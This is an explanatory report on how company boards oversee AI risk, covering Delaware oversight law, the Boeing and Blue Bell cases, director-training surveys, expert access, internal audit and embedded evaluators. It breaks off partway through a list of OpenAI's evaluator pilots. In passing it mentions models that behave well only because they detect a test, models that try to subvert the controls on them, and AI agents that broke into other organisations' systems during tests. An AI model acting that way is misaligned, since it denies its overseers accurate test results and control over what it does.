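# Board oversight of AI risk: director training, expert access, separate committees and anonymous employee reporting

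## How a board learns of AI risk, and where the process fails

Board oversight of AI risk is directors' supervision of the dangers posed by the artificial intelligence their company builds or uses. The board of directors appoints and supervises the company's top managers and is legally responsible for overseeing the company. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company day to day. *AI in the Boardroom*, by the lawyers Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), describes how this split applies to AI. Managers decide how to develop, test and sell a system, while directors make sure that every system has a clear owner, that someone monitors it and that employees have a way to flag problems. People who want to reform boards usually propose four remedies: training the directors, giving them access to experts, handing risk to a separate board committee, and letting employees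 report concerns anonymously.

A board normally includes independent directors, who are not employees and have no material tie to the company or its managers. It also delegates tasks to committees, which are small groups of directors. A written charter sets out each committee's duties and powers. American public companies must have an audit committee with a charter and independent members. This committee oversees the accounts and, in many companies, risk. No equivalent requirement exists for AI oversight, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes, so each board decides which directors oversee AI and how closely.

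Most directors serve part-time and meet a few times a year, and Bafus and colleagues say they depend "almost entirely" on management for the information they use to judge the company. Managers have an interest in looking competent, but even candid managers have to reduce the work of thousands of people to a few slides. A board that asks for more can receive so much that directors miss a danger in it. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware judge Zurn (2026) described how the board of Boeing, an aircraft maker with over 150,000 employees, met at least every other month and discussed airplane safety each time. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Shareholders who later sued the directors needed 95 pages to recite the warnings they saw in three years of routine reports.

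Many companies use the "three lines" model to organise how risk information flows. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how it would work at an AI company. The first line is the researchers and product developers, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Only internal audit gives directors an independent view, because the first two lines belong to management. Schuett cites critics who say that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

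### Four steps from danger to decision

For a warning to change what a company does, four things have to happen in order.

1. Someone notices a danger and raises it.
2. The warning reaches the directors.
3. The directors understand it.
4. They act on it.

The process has failed at different points in real cases. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets and never put the bolts back. As Zurn recounts, nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers made no record of the removal and closed the plug without a quality inspection. The process failed at the first step, leaving no report about that aircraft to pass upward.

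At Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, the second step failed. Managers received ten reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the year before an outbreak that killed three people. According to a case brief by VanHofwegen, the shareholder who sued in *Marchand v. Barnhill* alleged that none of the reports reached the board and that the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned them.

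The third step is harder to observe from outside. In 2023, Boeing's audit committee received a report on workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The rate of such errors had stayed level since 2021, and management's efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. The figures alone do not show whether this was an ordinary factory problem or a sign that the company could no longer vouch for its own records, and a director needs some understanding of how factories go wrong to know what to ask next. At the fourth step, a board can be convinced that something is wrong and still see its decision reversed, as happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days.

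The four remedies address different steps. Anonymous reporting is meant to improve the first step by making it safer to speak. It also improves the second if reports go to directors rather than to a manager who can hold them back. A separate committee helps mainly with the second step, since it gives warnings a fixed destination and some directors time to read them. Training addresses the third step, as does expert access, which lets directors question specialists without going through management. A specialist may also help with the second step by telling directors something that the board papers left out. Only the committee affects the fourth step, and only if its charter gives it real power over a decision.

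A company that adopts one remedy and neglects the others should expect a modest gain. If each of the four steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, about 41 per cent of warnings would end in action (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfecting only one step would raise the figure to about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in practice the steps are not independent, because employees who see warnings ignored stop giving them.

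### The duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to keep this chain in some kind of working order. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery, and the Delaware Supreme Court gave it its present form in 2006. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring the clear warnings, or "red flags", it produces.

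Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf. The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so shareholders must first plead specific facts showing that the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because a majority of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most of those facts come from board minutes and papers, which shareholders have a statutory right to request. The harder requirement is to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their duty. Zurn makes clear that even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, is not enough. The courts have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, a phrase repeated in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on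 Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

The Blue Bell case shows what can meet that standard. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, reinstated a shareholder's claim that a lower court had dismissed. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes the opinion as calling food safety "intrinsically critical" to the business of a company that makes only ice cream. The court held that the shareholder had adequately alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, and that management's work on it did not answer the claim. A board that leaves compliance entirely to management may fail in its duty by that fact alone, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019). The court also found that one director's personal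 and business relationships undermined his or her independence, which shows that a director whose biography says "independent" may not be.

Two years later, in September 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors, after crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. It refused to dismiss a suit over the board's oversight of airplane safety, a risk that Weil Gotshal (2021) calls "mission critical". Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, to keep at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the posts of chief executive and board chair.

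After the door plug blew off, shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed this second suit on 13 August 2026. The shareholders had argued that dozens of reports to the board were red flags. She rejected this on several grounds. Many reports concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, and courts leave decisions about how to handle such risk to directors. Some were too vague to put the board on notice. For example, directors heard that the aviation regulator had opened investigations, but the shareholders did not show that the board knew what these were about. Other reports described problems that managers were already working on. Others, on debris left in aircraft or poor control of tools, had no demonstrated link to the missing bolts. She considered the reports yellow flags at most, and reasoned that a contrary ruling risked turning thorough reporting into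 evidence of disloyalty.

That worry is fair, since boards would soon ask for fewer documents. But the ruling also makes a director who hears only that an investigation exists legally safer than one who hears the details, at least as long as some reporting system is in place. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to build a reporting system and a weaker reason to press for details.

The *Caremark* duty requires less of boards than many summaries suggest. It does not require that oversight succeed or that directors have what the courts call "omniscience". Directors have wide discretion over how they design the monitoring system, so the duty does not by itself oblige them to set up a separate risk committee, recruit an engineer or open an anonymous reporting line. Boeing's committee came out of a settlement. Bafus and colleagues say that *Caremark* does not require a deep technical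 understanding of an algorithm. They are discussing AI tools that help a board monitor its company, but it would be odd if the standard were higher for the products the company sells.

It is less certain how far the duty covers AI risk. Bafus and colleagues expect that it may extend to companies for which AI is mission critical. They cite a 2021 ruling on a data breach at the hotel group Marriott, in which the court rejected the claim against the directors but said that oversight must evolve as cybersecurity law does. The doctrine has two limits here. First, it distinguishes business risk from legal risk. If no statute or regulation covers a danger, a decision to accept it looks like a business judgement, and much of what worries people about advanced AI has been in that position. New safety laws for AI developers would turn some of those decisions into questions of legal risk. Second, the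 duty protects the company, so Boeing's settlement money went to Boeing. If an AI system did great harm to outsiders with little loss to its maker, the duty would give shareholders little to sue over.

### What would count as evidence that a remedy works

Legal compliance is therefore a poor test of whether oversight prevents harm. The strongest evidence for any of the four remedies would be fewer or smaller harms at companies that adopted it than at similar companies that did not. But severe accidents are rare, and a single firm's record proves little either way. Two kinds of intermediate evidence can help. The first is earlier detection, measured by the time between the first sign of a danger and the moment directors hear of it. Boeing set a target of informing its board or safety committee of significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The second is a changed decision,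 such as a delayed launch or a cancelled project, if there is reason to think the company would otherwise have gone ahead. Boeing pushed back its production targets for the 737 MAX several times before the blowout, but it might have done so under any board because suppliers were delivering defective parts.

Adoption rates do not meet this standard. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the three lines model. In 2021, 88 per cent of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said the same. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. A practice can spread for decades because companies copy one another and follow their regulators.

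Directors' satisfaction with a briefing is even weaker evidence, because those who missed something are the least able to notice it. The same caution applies to better-designed research that relies on perceptions. Schuett cites a 2020 survey by Carcello and colleagues, covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, which compared business units that internal audit had examined with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. Comparing units within the same company is a strength, but the survey did not measure the risk itself. Counts of employee reports are also ambiguous. In December 2023, Boeing's directors learned that employees had used its internal reporting platform less than the year before. This could mean that there was less to report or that fewer employees dared to report it.

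Even when a study measures harm, its results can mislead because companies adopt remedies for different reasons. Boeing created its safety committee because its aircraft had crashed. If many companies do the same, a simple comparison of companies with and without committees will make committees look dangerous, whereas they will look better than they are if careful companies adopt them first. Schuett considers randomised trials infeasible for arrangements like these, so the best available studies compare companies before and after a change, or use a rule that forced some companies to change.

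Most such studies come from banks and other established industries. A bank's risk committee has decades of data on loan losses, while a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may face a danger that has never produced a loss. Schuett expects that findings from other industries may not generalise, because AI companies are organised around research and their products create a broader range of risks. Fear of retaliation probably works much the same way in an AI company as in a bank, so evidence about the first step should apply fairly well. Evidence about the third step applies least well, because what directors have to understand is so different.

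## Training directors and recruiting directors who know AI

A board that knows too little about AI to understand a warning can train its current directors or recruit one who already knows the subject. Training gives every director some basic knowledge, ideally enough to follow a briefing and notice an evasive answer. A recruited expert can question engineers in technical detail and, unlike an outside adviser, has a vote. OpenAI recruited such a director when it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

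### What the training contains

In most training, managers or invited specialists brief the board during a meeting. Directors can also take outside courses, some of which end in a certificate. EqualAI, an American non-profit that advises companies on AI governance, recommends expert briefings and scenario workshops in its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, which also promotes EqualAI's own executive certification. The playbook repeats a list of six competencies from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American directors: foundational knowledge of AI, business assessment, business judgement, governance, ethical practice and continuous learning.

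The content of a briefing matters more than its length. *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for NACD by Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), describes two board sessions that would teach directors very different lessons. At an insurance company, in-house counsel and outside lawyers took the board through real lawsuits over data leaks, liability and biased systems. Another board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, one each from its own company, a competitor and a neighbouring industry. Seeing that competitors had already deployed AI gave those directors a sense of urgency, and they planned full-day workshops.

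A survey would count both sessions as AI training, though the first board learned how AI goes wrong and the second learned that it was falling behind. The guide leans towards the second kind of session, since discussion is meant to help directors see AI as "a tool for creating business value". That is a reasonable aim for a retailer deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but it does little for the board of a company whose managers already want to move fast.

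Directors who learn about AI only from the managers they supervise will learn what those managers consider important. Sandlin and colleagues use the term "circular governance" for the general problem of people setting the terms of their own oversight.

### A scenario exercise, step by step

Scenario exercises require more of directors than briefings do. Sandlin and colleagues describe one that a company ran as part of its mandatory director training. Independent experts led directors with no technical background through a simulated crisis over a lawsuit alleging discrimination by an AI system. The directors had to identify the risks and decide how the board should respond, and they also studied how other companies had responded. The exercise exposed gaps in the company's processes.

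An exercise of this kind might run as follows. The details are invented.

1. The facilitator tells the directors that a rejected job applicant has sued the company. She claims that its screening software marks down people over fifty, and a newspaper will print the story tomorrow.
2. The directors have twenty minutes to question someone playing the chief executive. They ask who approved the software, whether anyone tested it for age bias, and whether it is still screening applicants.
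3. The facilitator hands out an email. An analyst at the company noticed the pattern eight months ago and told her manager, who asked the supplier about it and accepted its assurance that nothing was wrong.
4. The board must now decide. It can switch the software off and delay several hundred hires, keep it running while an outside firm tests it, or leave the matter to management. It must also choose an investigator, because the managers who would normally investigate are the ones who ignored the analyst.
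5. The facilitator explains what companies did in comparable cases. The directors then list what would have brought the analyst's warning to them eight months earlier, such as a rule that any suspected discrimination goes to the audit committee.

The email is the most useful part of the exercise because it shows directors which facts they failed to ask for, whereas a briefing gives them facts that somebody else selected. The exercise also tests the route a warning takes through the company, so it can be worth running even if the directors learn nothing about machine learning.

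A frontier developer would need a different incident. For example, a test one week before a launch might suggest that a new model can help an amateur break into computer networks, while the company's engineers disagree about whether the test is reliable. The options would be similar: stop, continue while someone checks, or defer to management. But the choice would be harder because there would be no lawsuit and no harm yet.

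In a survey of just over 200 directors of American public companies, only 27 per cent said that their board's crisis exercises covered AI-related risks, compared with 63 per cent for cyberattacks and data breaches. The magazine Corporate Board Member carried out the survey in autumn 2025 with the research arm of Diligent, a company that sells software to boards, and reported the results in *What Directors Think 2026* (2026).

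### How common training and recruitment are

The EqualAI playbook cites two figures that recur in writing about boards and AI: 18 per cent of boards have an AI education plan for directors, and 66 per cent of respondents say their boards have little or no knowledge of AI. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different surveys and need careful interpretation.

In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 26 of 146 respondents (17.81 per cent) ticked "Established AI education plan for directors" from a list when asked which AI oversight activities their board had performed. Sandlin and colleagues cite the same question with 211 respondents and slightly different percentages for some other activities, so the figure is best treated as approximate. The respondents were also NACD members, and people who join an association that offers director education are probably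 keener on it than the average director.

The second figure comes from the second edition of Deloitte's *Governance of AI*. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025. Of these, 84 per cent were directors and the rest senior executives. Two-thirds said that their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79 per cent in mid-2024. These are respondents' opinions of their boards, since Deloitte did not test anyone's knowledge. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) attributes the two-thirds figure, in the same words, to McKinsey, which looks like a mistake.

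Training looks far more common in newer figures. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) draws on a March and April 2026 survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body for corporate secretaries and company lawyers. The table compares its results with those of the older surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | What the board had done or wanted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, 2025 | 146 people, American public companies | Established an AI education plan for directors | 18% |
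| Deloitte, early 2025 | 695 directors and executives, 56 countries | Provided foundational AI education to the board | 48% |
| | | Added AI specialists as new directors | 10% |
| Corporate Board Member, autumn 2025 | Just over 200 directors, American public companies | Wanted AI expertise in the next director | 28% |
| Deloitte, spring 2026 | 69 responses, public companies | Held management briefings or education sessions in the past six months | 77% |
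| | | Completed continuing education outside meetings | 39% |
| | | Considered AI expertise when recruiting directors | 14% |

Some of the rise from 18 to 77 per cent may be real, because this field changes quickly, but much of it must come from the wording of the questions. A board that had heard one presentation from its chief technology officer could truthfully answer yes to Deloitte's question in 2026, but not to the 2025 question about an education plan. The respondents also differed. Deloitte's respondents in 2026 were mainly the staff who organise board meetings, and they may remember a session that the directors have forgotten. NACD (2026) has since repeated its survey with 192 respondents, 92 per cent of them independent directors, but only its members can see the results.

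Together, the surveys suggest that most large public companies now tell their directors something about AI, but that only a minority follow a plan for doing so and few recruit directors who know AI. Every organisation behind the surveys sells courses, advice or software to boards, and so benefits if they find that boards need help. The surveys also cover business in general. Technology, media and telecommunications companies were only 15 per cent of the public companies in Deloitte's 2026 sample. The results therefore describe boards that mostly oversee the use of AI, and are weak evidence about boards of companies that build it.

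Directors with AI expertise are still rare. In the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest American listed companies, the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025, according to the press release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. Business Chief (2026), a trade magazine, attributes the 2025 figure to The Conference Board, a business research group. Axios cites another report in which 13 per cent of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI-related expertise. Companies write these disclosures themselves, without a common definition of AI expertise, and some directors told Corporate Board Member that they were unsure what the term means today.

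Demand for directors with AI expertise is higher than supply. In the same survey, only 8 per cent of directors said their board had strong AI expertise, the lowest share for any of the ten subjects listed, and 35 per cent reported a significant gap. AI expertise ranked fourth among the qualities they wanted in a new director, behind industry knowledge, financial or business expertise, and senior executive experience. Directors have long been wary of specialists who know little about running a company. Candidates with both AI expertise and senior management experience are hard to find, so some directors suggested looking beyond former chief executives and finance chiefs, for example to heads of information security.

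### Whether knowledge makes boards safer

Advocates of AI-literate boards often quote a finding from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, whose consortium of about seventy organisations includes consultancies and technology suppliers. In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Woerner describes how she and her colleagues used machine learning to search for 162 words associated with new technology in the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 American listed companies with revenue above $1 billion. A board counted as "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified, and 26 per cent of boards met this threshold. Those companies had an average return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below it.

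A gap of nearly 15 points is too large to credit to a few directors. Companies with savvy boards also had much higher market values, and a large, profitable company can attract well-known technologists to its board more easily than a struggling one. Woerner compared companies at one point in time, not before and after a specialist joined, so the companies' success may have helped them recruit these directors.

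The measure's history adds to the doubt. In 2019 the MIT group ran a similar analysis with 275 keywords for digital skills and found that companies with digitally savvy boards performed about 30 per cent better on several metrics. When the researchers applied the same keywords in 2024, 72 per cent of boards qualified as savvy and the link to performance had disappeared. They changed the keywords to cover newer technology and the link returned. Woerner attributes this to the older skills having become standard while the newer ones still give companies an edge. But successful companies may simply be early to put fashionable words in their directors' biographies, in which case any up-to-date list of such words would identify them.

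Even a proven effect on profit would be weak evidence about safety, because a high return on equity can result from taking more risk. A company that cuts a month of testing reaches the market sooner, which raises its return on equity unless something goes wrong before the accounts close. It can also raise that return by replacing shareholders' capital with debt, which leaves less equity to absorb a loss.

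Banks offer a better test of whether knowledge makes directors more cautious. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many people blamed directors who did not understand what their banks were doing, and called for more financial experts on bank boards. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more such experts among their independent directors had higher risk before the crisis, whether measured from balance sheets or market prices. These banks also performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

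*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, an earlier summary by Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011), covers commercial banks from 2003 to 2008. Its results came mainly from banks larger than the median. Banks with more directors who had financial expertise did not hold more real estate, but they entered the crisis with lower Tier 1 capital ratios, so they had less of their own money to absorb losses. The pattern held when the researchers left out the very largest banks.

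Minton and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the experts were more comfortable with complex financial products because they understood them. The other is that the experts knew they worked for shareholders, who keep the gains when a gamble succeeds and can lose only what they invested. A director who serves shareholders well may therefore favour more risk. Under the second explanation, the experts were doing their job competently, but that job did not include protecting everyone else from the bank's failure.

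The study cannot prove that the experts caused the risk-taking. The researchers looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve a strategy already chosen, and found none. That addresses one alternative explanation, but a bank with a complicated business may need directors from finance whatever its chief executive wants. The experts had also built careers in the industry and probably absorbed its attitudes, which a two-day course would not instil.

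Still, the finding applies well to AI, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI system, as they bore much of the cost of the banking crisis. A director recruited from an AI company may fully understand a test result showing that a system is dangerous and decide to launch it anyway, because the risk feels familiar or the gamble looks good for shareholders. Boards that want cautious experts should look at candidates' records of delaying or stopping projects as well as their technical knowledge.

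Both the MIT group and Minton and colleagues measured what directors already knew or claimed to know when they joined, and did not study training. The evidence for training is weaker. Sandlin and colleagues call their examples successful because directors became more engaged and later discussions more strategic, but they had no comparison group. They and EqualAI recommend scenario exercises without citing a trial of them.

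Such a trial should be feasible. Schuett's doubts about randomised trials concerned the structure of whole companies, whereas a course lasts a few hours. Researchers could recruit forty boards, train a random half this year and the rest next year, and put all forty through the same exercise before the second half is trained. They could then count how many boards in each half asked for the missing email before the facilitator produced it. This would test whether training helps boards detect problems earlier in an artificial exercise, but not whether it reduces actual harm.

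### Objections to training and to specialists

Critics point out that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The MIT results support them. A standard that 24 per cent of boards met in 2019 no longer distinguished strong companies five years later, and AI has changed faster than digital technology in general. Sandlin and colleagues doubt that quarterly meetings are enough to keep directors informed and suggest monthly or even fortnightly reports. These would help, but they would also add to directors' reading.

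Training should focus on questions that will stay useful for years, because facts about particular models go out of date within months. For example, directors can ask who tested a system, whether that person's bonus depended on the launch, what the tests left out, and what result would have stopped the launch. Scenario exercises are a better way to teach this than briefings on the latest products.

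False confidence is the more serious worry, because a director who wrongly believes he understands a risk will stop asking about it. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026) gives some support for this. The consultancy, which sells AI advice, surveyed 274 directors and 351 chief executives in March 2026. Three-quarters of the directors said they understood AI at least as well as their peers did. Nearly 40 per cent of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy, and about 60 per cent thought their boards were rushing.

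This evidence is weaker than it looks. Directors can know as much as their peers when all of them know very little, so the result is compatible with Deloitte's 66 per cent. Chief executives are not neutral judges of directors, who can dismiss them, and some will call a board ill-informed because it disagrees with them. BCG did not compare trained directors with untrained ones, so its survey cannot show whether training reduces or increases overconfidence. BCG also claims that directors who are unsure of their knowledge are more likely to want faster adoption, but that group appears to be the 2 per cent who described themselves as uncertain, or about five people.

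The risk that training makes directors overconfident probably depends on the kind of training. Directors who receive a certificate after a short presentation may think they have finished learning. An exercise in which they overlook a crucial email shows them, in front of their colleagues, that they have more to learn.

Recruiting a specialist may also lead the other directors to stop thinking about AI and defer to him or her. Nobody else can then tell if the specialist is wrong or too close to management, or take over when he or she is absent. Sandlin and colleagues warn boards against relying on a single expert director or committee, and advise them to check a candidate's claims to AI expertise. In the 2019 analysis that Woerner describes, companies with one or two digitally savvy directors performed no better than companies with none. One board's chair recalled that its first two such directors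 "talked mostly to each other", and that digital matters came into every discussion only after a third joined.

Three AI specialists would take up a large share of a board with perhaps ten seats, which also needs people who understand accounts, law and the company's customers. For most companies that use AI, that would be a poor use of seats. It is much easier to justify at a frontier developer, because AI is the whole business and the warnings its board receives will often be technical. The developer would still need to train its other directors, who have to judge between the specialists when they disagree.

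## Giving directors their own access to experts

Even a director well trained in AI has only one person's knowledge, and could at most suspect that a reassuring slide omits a bad test result. With expert access, the board can also question a specialist who has read the test records and knows the result was left out.

Directors can get their own access to experts in five main ways. The table shows how each would work if it were designed to give the board an independent view.

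| Route | Who picks the expert | Who pays | What the expert may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser hired by the board | Directors | The company, from a budget that directors control | Whatever directors can get management to hand over | Directors |
| Private session with safety staff | Directors choose whom to invite, from people management hired | The company, through salaries | Whatever the employee's job involves | Directors, usually by word of mouth |
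| Chief risk officer who reports to the board | Directors | The company, with directors setting the pay | Risk information from every department | Directors, and normally the chief executive |
| Internal audit | Directors appoint its head | The company, with directors approving the budget | Any record, system or employee | The audit committee |
| Outside evaluator who reports to directors | Directors | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | Whatever the contract allows | Directors, and sometimes the public |

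The company pays almost all of these experts, so the power to stop payment matters more than the source of the money. In practice, managers often hold powers that the table gives to directors. At OpenAI, for instance, the company's leaders brief the board's safety committee on tests of major models, according to Quartz's 2024 article *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

Private sessions cost the least. The chief executive leaves the room, and the directors question an employee such as the head of safety testing. They might ask which result worries her most and whether she would launch the model. The New York Stock Exchange already requires the audit committees of its listed companies to meet internal auditors separately from management. However, an employee who criticises a launch must go back to work for the people who wanted it. Directors can ease this pressure by holding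 a session at every meeting, so that nobody has to request one.

### What the law says about hiring and relying on experts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the audit committee of an American listed company hire independent lawyers and other advisers when it considers them necessary. The company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate, so managers cannot block an adviser by refusing to pay. The act gives this power only to audit committees, so a separate committee that takes over AI risk needs the same power in its charter. A private company does not have to grant it to anyone.

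Delaware law also encourages directors to take advice. Under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely reasonably and in good faith on expert advice (Uebler, 2020, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*). They can also rely on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. To rely on an outside expert, directors must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". Delaware's parallel rule on dividends uses the same words (FindLaw, 2026).

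Those words allow managers to choose the expert. A director who relies on a competent consultant chosen by the chief executive can have the same protection as one who insisted on choosing the consultant. The rule therefore gives boards a reason to get advice, but little reason to make sure it is independent.

The limits of the protection are also disputed. The law firm Skadden (2014) argued that a Delaware decision about the ambulance company Rural/Metro left a gap in it even for conscientious directors. The court found that an investment bank advising the board on the company's sale had been trying to win work financing the buyer, which shows that even a board's own adviser can have divided loyalties. Uebler argues that directors with a personal interest in a decision should have the protection too.

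According to a commentary on Mondaq, an AI system does not count as an expert under this rule because the statute is premised on a human who can exercise professional judgement and answer for it. Anthropic has already had its model Mythos 5 review the company's own risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Directors might learn something from such a review, but if the commentary is right, they could not safely rely on it until a qualified person had checked it.

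Expert advice can also increase a director's legal exposure. A specialist's written warning that names a danger and its likely cause is much closer to a red flag than the vague reports in the second Boeing case. If the board ignores the warning, it becomes evidence against the board. Some company lawyers will probably conclude that it is safer not to ask for expert advice.

### The chief risk officer's reporting line

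A chief risk officer is the executive in charge of risk management. An officer who reports to the chief executive may need to criticise the plans of the person who controls their pay and career. In Switzerland, the regulator FINMA addresses this by making bank boards responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit.

The best-known evidence on the reporting line comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), which studied up to 372 American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly smaller losses on their shares and a significantly higher return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The comparison controlled for the chief executive's shareholding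 and the board's size and independence. These more familiar features of governance mostly had no significant link to performance, or a negative one.

Return on equity is a better guide to a bank's safety in a crisis than in good years, because earlier gambles turn into losses. But Aebi and colleagues measured outcomes for shareholders, and a bank can protect its shareholders while passing harm to others. The reporting line may also be more a sign of caution than a cause of it. A chief executive who lets the risk officer report directly to the board probably already listened to that officer, and controlling for board size does not remove this difference between banks.

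The result is still worth comparing with that of Minton and colleagues, who found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors did worse in the same crisis. Together, the two studies suggest that a board may gain more from an independent source of information than from having more expertise itself. This reading is tentative because it rests on two correlations from one crisis, and it needs testing in other periods and industries. Neither study shows how often boards follow the advice they get, which is hard to observe because board minutes are private and rejected advice seldom becomes public unless something goes wrong.

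### Internal audit at AI companies

A chief risk officer also has a reputation to protect, since the officer's reports describe systems he or she helped to build. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that boards therefore need a second source. The chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that estimate. For example, the risk officer might report that a new model failed nearly all its hacking tests. An auditor could add that the testers gave it ten minutes per task, when a real attacker would give it a week.

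Schuett lists several reasons why a developer's tests may mislead its board. The company may never have tested for a particular danger. Laboratory results may not predict what a model does in use. The people who test a model during training often built it and want to release it. Most tests also record only behaviour, so they would mislead if a model behaved well because it had detected the test. An internal audit team could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. It could also hire outsiders to test the company's security by trying to breach it.

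Auditors could also check whether the company keeps its safety promises. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks that committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. Because a pause would be so expensive, everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people were applying the framework or merely filling in forms. Schuett adds that internal audit could receive employees' concerns and pass them to the board.

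Judging by public information, he found no frontier developer that appeared to have such a team. He concedes three limits.

- Internal audit adds friction. Auditors annoy senior researchers, and if they found a serious flaw in a risk assessment, repeating the work could delay a launch by weeks or months.
- Managers can capture it. An audit team may be independent on paper while executives influence it informally, so the board also needs outsiders.
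- It depends on the people. Few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI, and nobody has yet developed an audit method for frontier models.

The friction is mostly an argument in favour, because if a test was flawed, the board should want a delay to repeat it. The shortage of skilled people is more serious, because an auditor who cannot rerun a test can only confirm that someone signed the form. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, but building a team that can challenge the company's best engineers would take time.

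Research on other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Fraud has known patterns and auditors can look for it in a company's accounts, so these findings apply better to checking whether a company follows its own rules than to judging whether those rules would contain a dangerous model. Schuett himself says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 boardroom dispute.

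Directors who receive uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, auditors and outside testers can suffer what auditors call "assurance fatigue", and a risk that nobody covered can still go unnoticed. Schuett suggests that assurance providers use the same terms and thresholds and, where possible, submit a joint report.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models from a distance, shortly before launch. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a period and can study how it trains, monitors and uses its models. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord whose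 terms included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

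Anthropic's October agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is stronger. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. METR can publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only information in certain narrow categories. This is a good arrangement because Anthropic agreed to those categories before it knew what METR would find.

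OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November, and they are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
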